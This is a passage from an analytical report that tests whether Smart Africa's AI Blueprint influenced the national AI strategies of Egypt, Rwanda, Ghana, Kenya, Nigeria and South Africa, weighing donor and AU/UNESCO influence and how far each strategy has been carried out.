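Egypt's strategy for 2025 to 2030 is a better test, because Egypt could easily have used the Blueprint when drafting it. The strategy's chapter titled "AI Strategy Blueprint" sets out Egypt's own six pillars (governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem and talent) and 21 initiatives. Its similarity in name to Smart Africa's Blueprint is a coincidence.

The Government of Egypt names the countries it studied as models: Brazil, China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None of them is in sub-Saharan Africa. To measure progress, it combined four global indexes into a framework with 89 indicators. The introduction to its roadmap refers to the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A claim that more computing power raises GDP comes from a white paper promoted by Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer. The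 chapters on benchmarks, pillars and evaluation do not mention the Blueprint, although its influence would be most likely to appear there.

Egypt does take African cooperation seriously. It chairs the AU's working group on AI and plans to find projects that fit the "Africa AI Strategy". It seems to have put its effort into the AU's process.

### How Rwanda wrote its policy

If the Blueprint had shaped any national document, Rwanda's would be a likely candidate, because Rwanda is central to Smart Africa and contributed to the Blueprint.

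However, work on Rwanda's policy began before the Blueprint's launch. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020), the government engaged The Future Society, the non-profit that later ran Ghana's process, to support a national strategy in 2020 and 2021, with FAIR Forward implementing the project. In *Artificial Intelligence Background*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation names itself and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority as the policy's developers. The three supporters it credits do not include Smart Africa. They are FAIR Forward, The Future Society and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, which belongs to a World Economic Forum network.

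iAfrica dates the policy's approval to April 2023. OECD's table has 2022, but April 2023 fits better with the policy's implementation plan, which starts in the 2023/24 financial year.

The ministry's published summary, *The National AI Policy*, describes a substantial consultation. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops, and the team ran eight surveys and interviewed people from different sectors. The team combined this with a study of the strengths and weaknesses of AI in Rwanda. The consultation identified healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture as priority sectors.

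The policy has six priority areas and 14 recommendations. Four would build skills by retraining workers, funding university research, preparing schoolchildren with the help of a new "Teacher Corps", and making it easier for students and professionals to move between Rwanda and other countries. Two more are about computing power, which Rwanda wants to make affordable at home and sell to the rest of the continent. Another would set up a task force to write rules for sharing data.

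The remaining recommendations are mostly about getting people to use and trust AI. The government would train regulators, measure the country's readiness for AI every year, buy AI from local suppliers, invest in start-ups alongside specialist funds, and create a Presidential Council on AI. It would also promote ethical guidelines the utilities regulator had written and take part in international discussions of AI policy.

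The table compares the six areas with the Blueprint's five pillars.

| Rwanda's priority area | Nearest pillar in the Blueprint | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Skills and AI literacy | Human capital | Closely, though visas for skilled workers belong under networking |
| 2. Infrastructure and computing capacity | Infrastructure | Closely |
| 3. Data strategy | Infrastructure | Closely |
| 4. AI in the public sector | None | Poorly, apart from training for regulators |
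| 5. AI in the private sector | From lab to market | Closely |
| 6. Ethical guidelines | Regulation | Mostly |

Most of Rwanda's policy fits the Blueprint's five pillars, but so does the second edition of Egypt's strategy. Egypt's talent pillar matches human capital, its data and infrastructure pillars match infrastructure, and its governance pillar matches regulation. Its technology and ecosystem pillars cover "from lab to market" and most of networking. Egypt's pillars arguably fit better than Rwanda's policy areas, since Rwanda has no separate area for networking and has one for the public sector, which the Blueprint lacks. Comparing headings therefore makes Egypt look like the closer follower, even though Rwanda contributed to the Blueprint and Egypt names other models for its strategy. Such a comparison is no use for detecting influence, because the five pillars came from a European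 survey designed to fit almost any strategy.

Rwanda's implementation plan includes regulatory sandboxes, as the Blueprint recommends, but the Kenyan task force had already suggested them. For computing, the Blueprint proposes a shared platform, whereas Rwanda plans to study whether it could host a very large data centre for the whole continent. The two ideas could coexist, but the second gives Rwanda a much larger role.

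The summary mentions Smart Africa once, in a list of international platforms for Rwanda to join, and does not mention the Blueprint. The listing is odd because Rwanda is already at the centre of the alliance. Whoever compiled it was probably naming well-known organisations without thinking much about Smart Africa in particular.

The summary refers readers to a longer policy document that may cite the Blueprint, so the Blueprint's omission from the summary is only moderate evidence against its influence. But Rwanda had engaged its own advisers before the Blueprint was finished, whether or not the longer document cites it.

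### The same donors and consultants

Many of the same organizations supported Rwanda's and Ghana's AI strategies. FAIR Forward and The Future Society worked on both, and FAIR Forward also supplied two of the Blueprint's editors. If FAIR Forward gave similar advice each time, the three documents would resemble one another even if nobody working on either strategy had read the Blueprint.

The way Rwanda and Ghana organised their strategies gives some support to this case. Both give data its own heading, whereas the Blueprint puts it under infrastructure, and both have a separate heading for AI in the public sector. On these points, the two strategies are closer to each other than either is to the Blueprint. They also came out of similar processes, with a study of the country's strengths and weaknesses followed by a series of workshops.

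I would not rest much on the headings alone, because Egypt's 2021 strategy has an "AI for Government" pillar too.

FAIR Forward has ways to spread ideas besides Smart Africa's Blueprint. According to BMZ Digital's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics*, it ran a peer-learning programme for officials from Ghana, India, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda, which grew into the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network. These officials could learn from one another without using the Blueprint. FAIR Forward and the network have also supported an AI policy playbook with tips for policymakers and profiles of seven countries, five of them African (FAIR Forward, 2025).

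The German role may be larger than the published strategies suggest. FAIR Forward says it tries to stay in the background because governments and the public can see outside help with an AI strategy as foreign influence. In one unnamed "large African country", GIZ hired a contractor to run the consultation and draft the strategy in close coordination with the ministry. FAIR Forward calls its part "neutral facilitation", but also says that GIZ was open about its values on responsible AI. Choosing and paying the drafter gives GIZ considerable influence, even if the ministry has the final say.

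Comparing the influence of the Blueprint and its sponsor by counting citations will tend to favour the Blueprint. A drafter who uses the Blueprint can cite it in a footnote, but a consultant's advice in a meeting usually leaves no reference.

The best reply to the common-cause argument is that German support may spread partly through Smart Africa. For example, the Blueprint editor who worked on Ghana's project could have brought GIZ's ideas to it. FAIR Forward has used the alliance this way elsewhere, designing a start-up programme on AI and climate change so that Smart Africa could repeat it. If an idea went from GIZ to the Blueprint and then to a ministry, the Blueprint still mattered.

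Ghana had help from GIZ, The Future Society and Smart Africa at the same time, so its case does not show which of them the ideas came through. Rwanda is a more useful case because it produced a similar policy with help from GIZ and The Future Society, without Smart Africa among its named supporters. This suggests that the Blueprint was probably not necessary for Ghana either. A country that had worked from the Blueprint without German help would be good evidence for the Blueprint's influence.

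Besides donors, national strategies depend on events and political motives that neither a blueprint nor a consultant can do much to control. FAIR Forward found that events outside the technical work usually decided when a government adopted its strategy, and that in one country an election changed the political will to carry it out. It adds that some governments may want a strategy mainly to signal that they are aware of new technology.

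### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Kenya adopted its strategy in 2025, six years after the Kenyan task force report that the Blueprint drew on. It also had help from FAIR Forward, the German programme that sponsored the Blueprint. Elikplim Sabblah, a technical adviser at FAIR Forward, counted Rwanda's policy and Kenya's strategy among the programme's notable initiatives, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. If Kenya's drafters cite the Blueprint, that would show they knew of it but not that they needed it, since they could also draw on the earlier Kenyan report and FAIR Forward's help.

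Nigeria's communications ministry also published its strategy in 2025. Nigeria had begun work while the consultants were still writing the Blueprint, so an early start is again a possible explanation. But Nigeria was not one of the countries in FAIR Forward's original peer-learning programme. If its strategy credits the Blueprint for a particular measure, shared German support would explain this less convincingly than in Kenya, unless Nigeria is the large country that FAIR Forward declines to name.

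South Africa still had no national AI policy after the government withdrew its draft in April 2026. Its communications department had published a policy framework in 2024, and the OECD listed the strategy itself as under development.

According to the Blueprint, South Africa already had an expert advisory group on a national strategy and a long report from a presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution". Yet the country that knew the Blueprint best still could not agree on a policy for more than four years. This suggests that a lack of preparation or guidance was not the main cause of the delay, though it does not show that the Blueprint's advice was bad.

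### The African Union and UNESCO

The Blueprint had competitors at the continental level from the start. In August 2021, three months before the Blueprint's launch, the AU's development agency published a technology report with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence for Africa* (AUDA-NEPAD, 2021). The agency, which was also a listed contributor to the Blueprint, later produced a white paper and roadmap that called for a continent-wide strategy. IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research, supported that work (IDRC, *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*), so Germany was not the only donor paying for this kind of advice.

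The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* (African Union, 2024) in July 2024. The OECD describes it as an overarching framework for the continent and notes its call for an African charter on trustworthy AI. Like the Blueprint, it leaves governments to write their own strategies, but the AU's own institutions approved it.

The two documents are not entirely separate. Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa, a Blueprint editor who also worked on Ghana's strategy, contributed to the AU's. So did Rachel Adams, who had chaired South Africa's expert advisory group and whose presentation the Blueprint cites. They could have brought some of the Blueprint's ideas into the AU's strategy. But Gakwaya was one of many contributors, who also included the African Development Bank, the UN's economic commission for Africa and several people from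 UNESCO. African AI documents may be similar in good part because a small number of specialists work on them.

The AU thanks UNESCO for technical support, so UNESCO had influence at the continental level as well as through its own recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO's 193 member states approved the recommendation on 23 November 2021, less than two weeks after the Blueprint's launch. Almost every strategy that came late enough to use the Blueprint could also have used the recommendation. UNESCO follows it up with readiness assessments, which review a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure and can feed directly into a national strategy. A ministry may well find an assessment of its own country more useful than a general guide.

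Ghana's revised strategy and the second edition of Egypt's both refer to UNESCO's recommendation. The recommendation is a plausible source for their material on ethics, but it contains less advice on start-ups and data centres than the Blueprint and the donors' consultants provided.

The AU's strategy came too late to explain Rwanda's policy or the original version of Ghana's. It matters more for Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt, which all published strategies after mid-2024.

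## How far the strategies have been carried out

Even a strategy based entirely on the Blueprint would have little effect if the government never acted on it. The Blueprint urged governments to focus on action, so whether they carried out their strategies is a fair test of its practical effect. This is separate from whether it influenced what the strategies say, since a government can neglect a strategy it took from the Blueprint or carry out one it wrote independently.

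A strategy may also be useful even if the government carries out few of its measures. Donors can use it to choose projects, ministries to plan training, and legislators to draft laws. This defence is reasonable, but supporting it requires cases in which the strategy came first and the money or the law followed.

### Comparing countries

The widest comparison is by Shehu and Onunwa (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, who wrote it for Column, a content and research studio. They scored each country out of 24 on twelve criteria, which cover policy design, capacity to implement, governance and accountability, and external engagement. Egypt and Ethiopia led with 20, followed by Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa with 19. Botswana came last with 3, below the Republic of Congo with 6. (They put the number of countries at 20 but profile 24.)

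A government can score highly without having carried out its strategy. Only three of the twelve criteria are about implementation, and one of those is how widely the government consulted. South Africa, whose policy was still a draft, scored 19, three points more than Rwanda, which had adopted its policy in 2023. Lesotho, which also had only a draft, scored the same as Rwanda.

Shehu and Onunwa write that "only a fraction" of countries have attached budgets, laws or monitoring to their strategies, but give no count. Based on the country profiles, about half a dozen governments had put money specifically into AI. Most of the sums were small. Zambia set aside 8 million kwacha (about $335,000) and Ethiopia 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million). Senegal and Benin had estimated what their strategies would cost, which is not the same as allocating the money.

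The review found no binding AI legislation anywhere, although Mauritius has had narrow rules on AI-enabled investment advice since 2021. Most strategies also lacked indicators or a reporting system. Benin's strategy has indicators, but the government had not published any results.

The profiles contain errors. Shehu and Onunwa say the second edition of Egypt's strategy has four pillars, when it has six, and they give Tanzania's score as both 10 and 13. Differences of a point or two between countries' scores therefore mean very little.

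Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries for "framework depth", meaning how specific they are about institutions, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. They rated twelve countries' documents "Substantive" and Mauritania's "Moderate". They warn that such documents often promise more than governments can soon deliver, and that the ratings do not directly measure implementation.

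The table sets these ratings beside Shehu and Onunwa's scores and what they found about funding in October 2025.

| Country | Score out of 24 | Framework depth | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | Substantive | No budget lines in the strategy |
| Ethiopia | 20 | Substantive | 1.13 billion birr for the national AI institute |
| Kenya | 19 | Substantive | 152 billion shillings (about $1.1 billion) planned to 2030 |
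| Senegal | 18 | Substantive | Costed at 26 billion CFA francs (about $46 million) for 2024–2028 |
| Nigeria | 18 | Substantive | No budget lines; $3.5 million from outside partners |
| Ghana | 17 | Substantive | No financing framework |
| Rwanda | 16 | Substantive | $76.5 million needed over five years; no budget line |
| Mauritania | 14 | Moderate | No published allocation |
| Benin | 13 | Substantive | Costed at 4.68 billion CFA francs (about $8.3 million) |

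The scale puts nearly every country in the same category, so it cannot show which countries are ahead. The results suggest that vague planning is not the main obstacle to carrying out the strategies, since Ghana and Rwanda had detailed documents but no clear source of funding.

Senior officials from 12 African countries attended a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. According to the OECD's account, most of these countries are still developing clear mandates, coordination between ministries and monitoring. AI projects often lack stable funding and technical staff after the pilot ends, and foreign aid is shrinking. The officials probably know these obstacles better than someone reading their strategies from outside. But the OECD does not score countries or say which official described which problem, so its account cannot be used to compare progress in countries such as Rwanda and Ghana.

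### Rwanda's office and its successor

Rwanda's AI policy sets deadlines against which its implementation can be checked. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation scheduled more than 70 activities over five financial years, starting in 2023/24. It also proposed opening a Responsible AI Office within the ministry in the policy's first year to coordinate the work and monitor progress.

The office seems to have opened roughly on time. In June 2024, 14 months after the policy's approval, Victor Muvunyi, a ministry official, told The New Times that the ministry had "established an AI office". Shehu and Onunwa still called it "planned" in October 2025, but this was probably out of date.

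The Responsible AI Office may not have had enough authority. On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet approved a separate National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which iAfrica reports will take over the office's responsibilities. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, the minister, Paula Ingabire, said that several institutions were doing important work on AI, "yet none holding a single mandate" to drive it nationally, and that "readiness is not the same as delivery." The policy had given the office the job of coordination three years earlier, so she came close to admitting that the arrangement had not worked.

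President Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, had spent five years at Smart Africa, where he managed a digital services unit. His appointment gives a former Smart Africa manager a role in carrying out Rwanda's policy, but it has no known connection with the Blueprint.

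The scheduled activities are harder to check. The best evidence is in CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), a review of public documents by a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The clearest success is in data sharing. The policy called for a task force to write rules for it, and in May 2025 the Cabinet approved a National Data Sharing Policy, under which public bodies sign legally binding agreements to exchange data.

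The annual AI readiness index has made less progress. Rwanda has had a framework for measuring readiness since October 2022, before it adopted the policy, but CIPIT found no published results from successive rounds. The plan also scheduled two studies for the first year, one of the country's computing infrastructure and one of the economics of large data centres. CIPIT does not mention either, though the government may have done them without publishing them.

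CIPIT concludes that the policy's operational effect is "not yet evidenced in the public record". UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, a policy brief from April 2026, supports this conclusion. It still lists putting the implementation plan into operation as a priority, even though the third of the plan's five years was nearly over. It also describes computing power as scarce and expensive, the problem the policy's infrastructure section was meant to solve.

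Some of Rwanda's AI work falls outside the plan's timetable. Hanyurwimfura (2026) reports in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* that in March 2025 the government said it would develop 50 AI applications in areas such as health care, education and agriculture. He also finds that Rwanda lacks clear enforcement mechanisms and the institutional capacity to monitor compliance. His account needs some caution because he calls the 2023 policy "forthcoming" in places.

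### Ghana's late start

Ghana launched the revised version of its strategy three and a half years after the original was delivered in October 2022. The original was meant to run from 2023 to 2033, so about a third of that period had passed before the government formally started.

The delay makes it difficult to credit the strategy with what happened in the meantime. Shehu and Onunwa cite vaccine deliveries by the drone company Zipline and Google's AI centre in Accra as signs that implementation was under way. But these are private ventures, and Google opened its centre in 2019, before the strategy was drafted. The OECD lists the government's One Million Coders Programme among Ghana's current initiatives. The programme fits the strategy's aims on skills, but it also began before the strategy was launched.

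The revised strategy makes two commitments that will be easier to check. It plans a Responsible AI Authority, where the earlier version planned only an office, and a fund of 5 billion cedis for 2025–2030. The fund would address Shehu and Onunwa's main objection to the earlier version, that it set timelines without a plan to pay for them. However, more than a year of the fund's term had passed by the launch, and it is unclear how much of the money the government has found. Seven months after the launch, it is too early to call either commitment a failure.

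### Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria

Egypt has the best-defined timetable of the three countries. Its 2025–2030 strategy has indicators for one, three and five years, so the first set should have been due in 2026. The OECD does not report whether Egypt met them, but it does report that the government has built Karnak, an Arabic language model, and uses it to process official documents and support public services. Shehu and Onunwa add that 1,300 people graduated from an AI training scheme in July 2025. Egypt is therefore probably ahead of Rwanda and Ghana in carrying out its strategy, although that strategy shows little sign of the Blueprint's influence.

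The table's figure of 152 billion shillings for Kenya may be an estimated cost rather than committed funding. Shehu and Onunwa first write that the government "committed" this amount and later that it "estimated" this cost. If the second description is right, Kenya does not yet have the money for its strategy. In July 2026, CIPIT judged that Kenya's readiness depends less on having a strategy than on how quickly the country funds and builds the infrastructure, data and skills.

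Kenya also best supports the argument that a strategy can lead to later rules. Within 16 months of launching its strategy in March 2025, the government had set up a Cabinet committee to steer it and published a draft AI policy for comment. The draft would create a national AI council and divide the work among public institutions and counties. The communications regulator also has a sandbox for AI products, an idea that predates the Blueprint in Kenya.

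The Senate is also considering an AI bill, but CIPIT notes that it came before the ministry had finished its policy and when implementation of the strategy had barely begun. The strategy may therefore have had little influence on the bill.

Nigeria relied on outside money from the start. UNDP, UNESCO, Meta, Google and Microsoft together provided $3.5 million in 2024 to begin work on the draft strategy. In 2025 the government launched N-ATLAS, a language model that covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The government did not publish the final strategy until that year, so work on the model must have begun under the draft or independently of it.

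Nigeria and Rwanda each have an "AI Scaling Hub" with the Gates Foundation, which committed $7.5 million to Rwanda's, according to *TechHub Chronicles* (2025), published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation. Both hubs work on health, agriculture and education. Health and agriculture are among Rwanda's priority sectors, but education is not. The foundation also planned similar hubs in other African countries. This looks more like a donor bringing its own programme to several governments than a donor following their strategies, though having a strategy may have made Rwanda and Nigeria more attractive partners.

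### The continental proposals

The Blueprint's proposals for the continent included common data protection rules, shared data, a federated cloud and joint investment funds.

Data protection is still mostly national. Shehu and Onunwa report that 35 African countries have data protection laws, but they recommend that regional blocs harmonise the standards, which implies that this has not happened yet. The AU has a treaty that covers personal data, the Malabo Convention, but adopted it in 2014, seven years before the Blueprint's launch.

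Governments have made little progress on sharing data across borders, and some of their rules make it harder. Rwanda, for example, allows organisations to store personal data abroad only with the permission of its cyber security authority. Rwanda's new data sharing policy applies to the country's public bodies.

Researchers have done more. Masakhane, a grassroots network that began in 2018, has produced open datasets and benchmarks covering over 100 African languages, according to the OECD. Governments have also cooperated somewhat. In 2025, for example, Benin launched a voice model for the Fon language with Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. But Masakhane is older than the Blueprint, and the Fon model is a single project, far short of a common data space.

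The federated cloud has not been built. In 2026 the OECD was still recommending that governments develop shared computing and cross-border data frameworks through the AU and regional blocs. Governments have so far built mainly national facilities, such as Senegal's data centre at Diamniadio and a €15 million centre in Nouakchott that the EU and the European Investment Bank helped Mauritania pay for. In March 2026, East African ministers adopted a declaration that calls for a regional AI capability and a centre of excellence for emerging technologies. Both are close to the Blueprint's ideas but are still proposals.

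African leaders made the most ambitious investment promise at the Kigali summit in April 2025, where their joint declaration announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. This matches the Blueprint's call for joint funds, but it is much less clear that the money exists. Six months later, Shehu and Onunwa were still recommending a regional AI fund, through the AU or the southern African bloc, without mentioning the one announced in Kigali. The OECD's 2026 account treats finance as one of the main obstacles and does not mention the fund either.

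The Africa AI Council has made more progress. CIPIT reports that 49 African countries endorsed the Kigali declaration, which backed a council under Smart Africa's steering committee to coordinate the declaration's implementation. Smart Africa has since launched the council, and its members have met in person.

The council is the nearest thing to the regional coordination mechanism that the Blueprint proposed, and Smart Africa is behind both, so some of the thinking probably carried over. But the proposal was so general that almost any continental committee on AI would fit it. The declaration's drafters certainly knew of the Blueprint, but they could have come up with the idea of a council without it.
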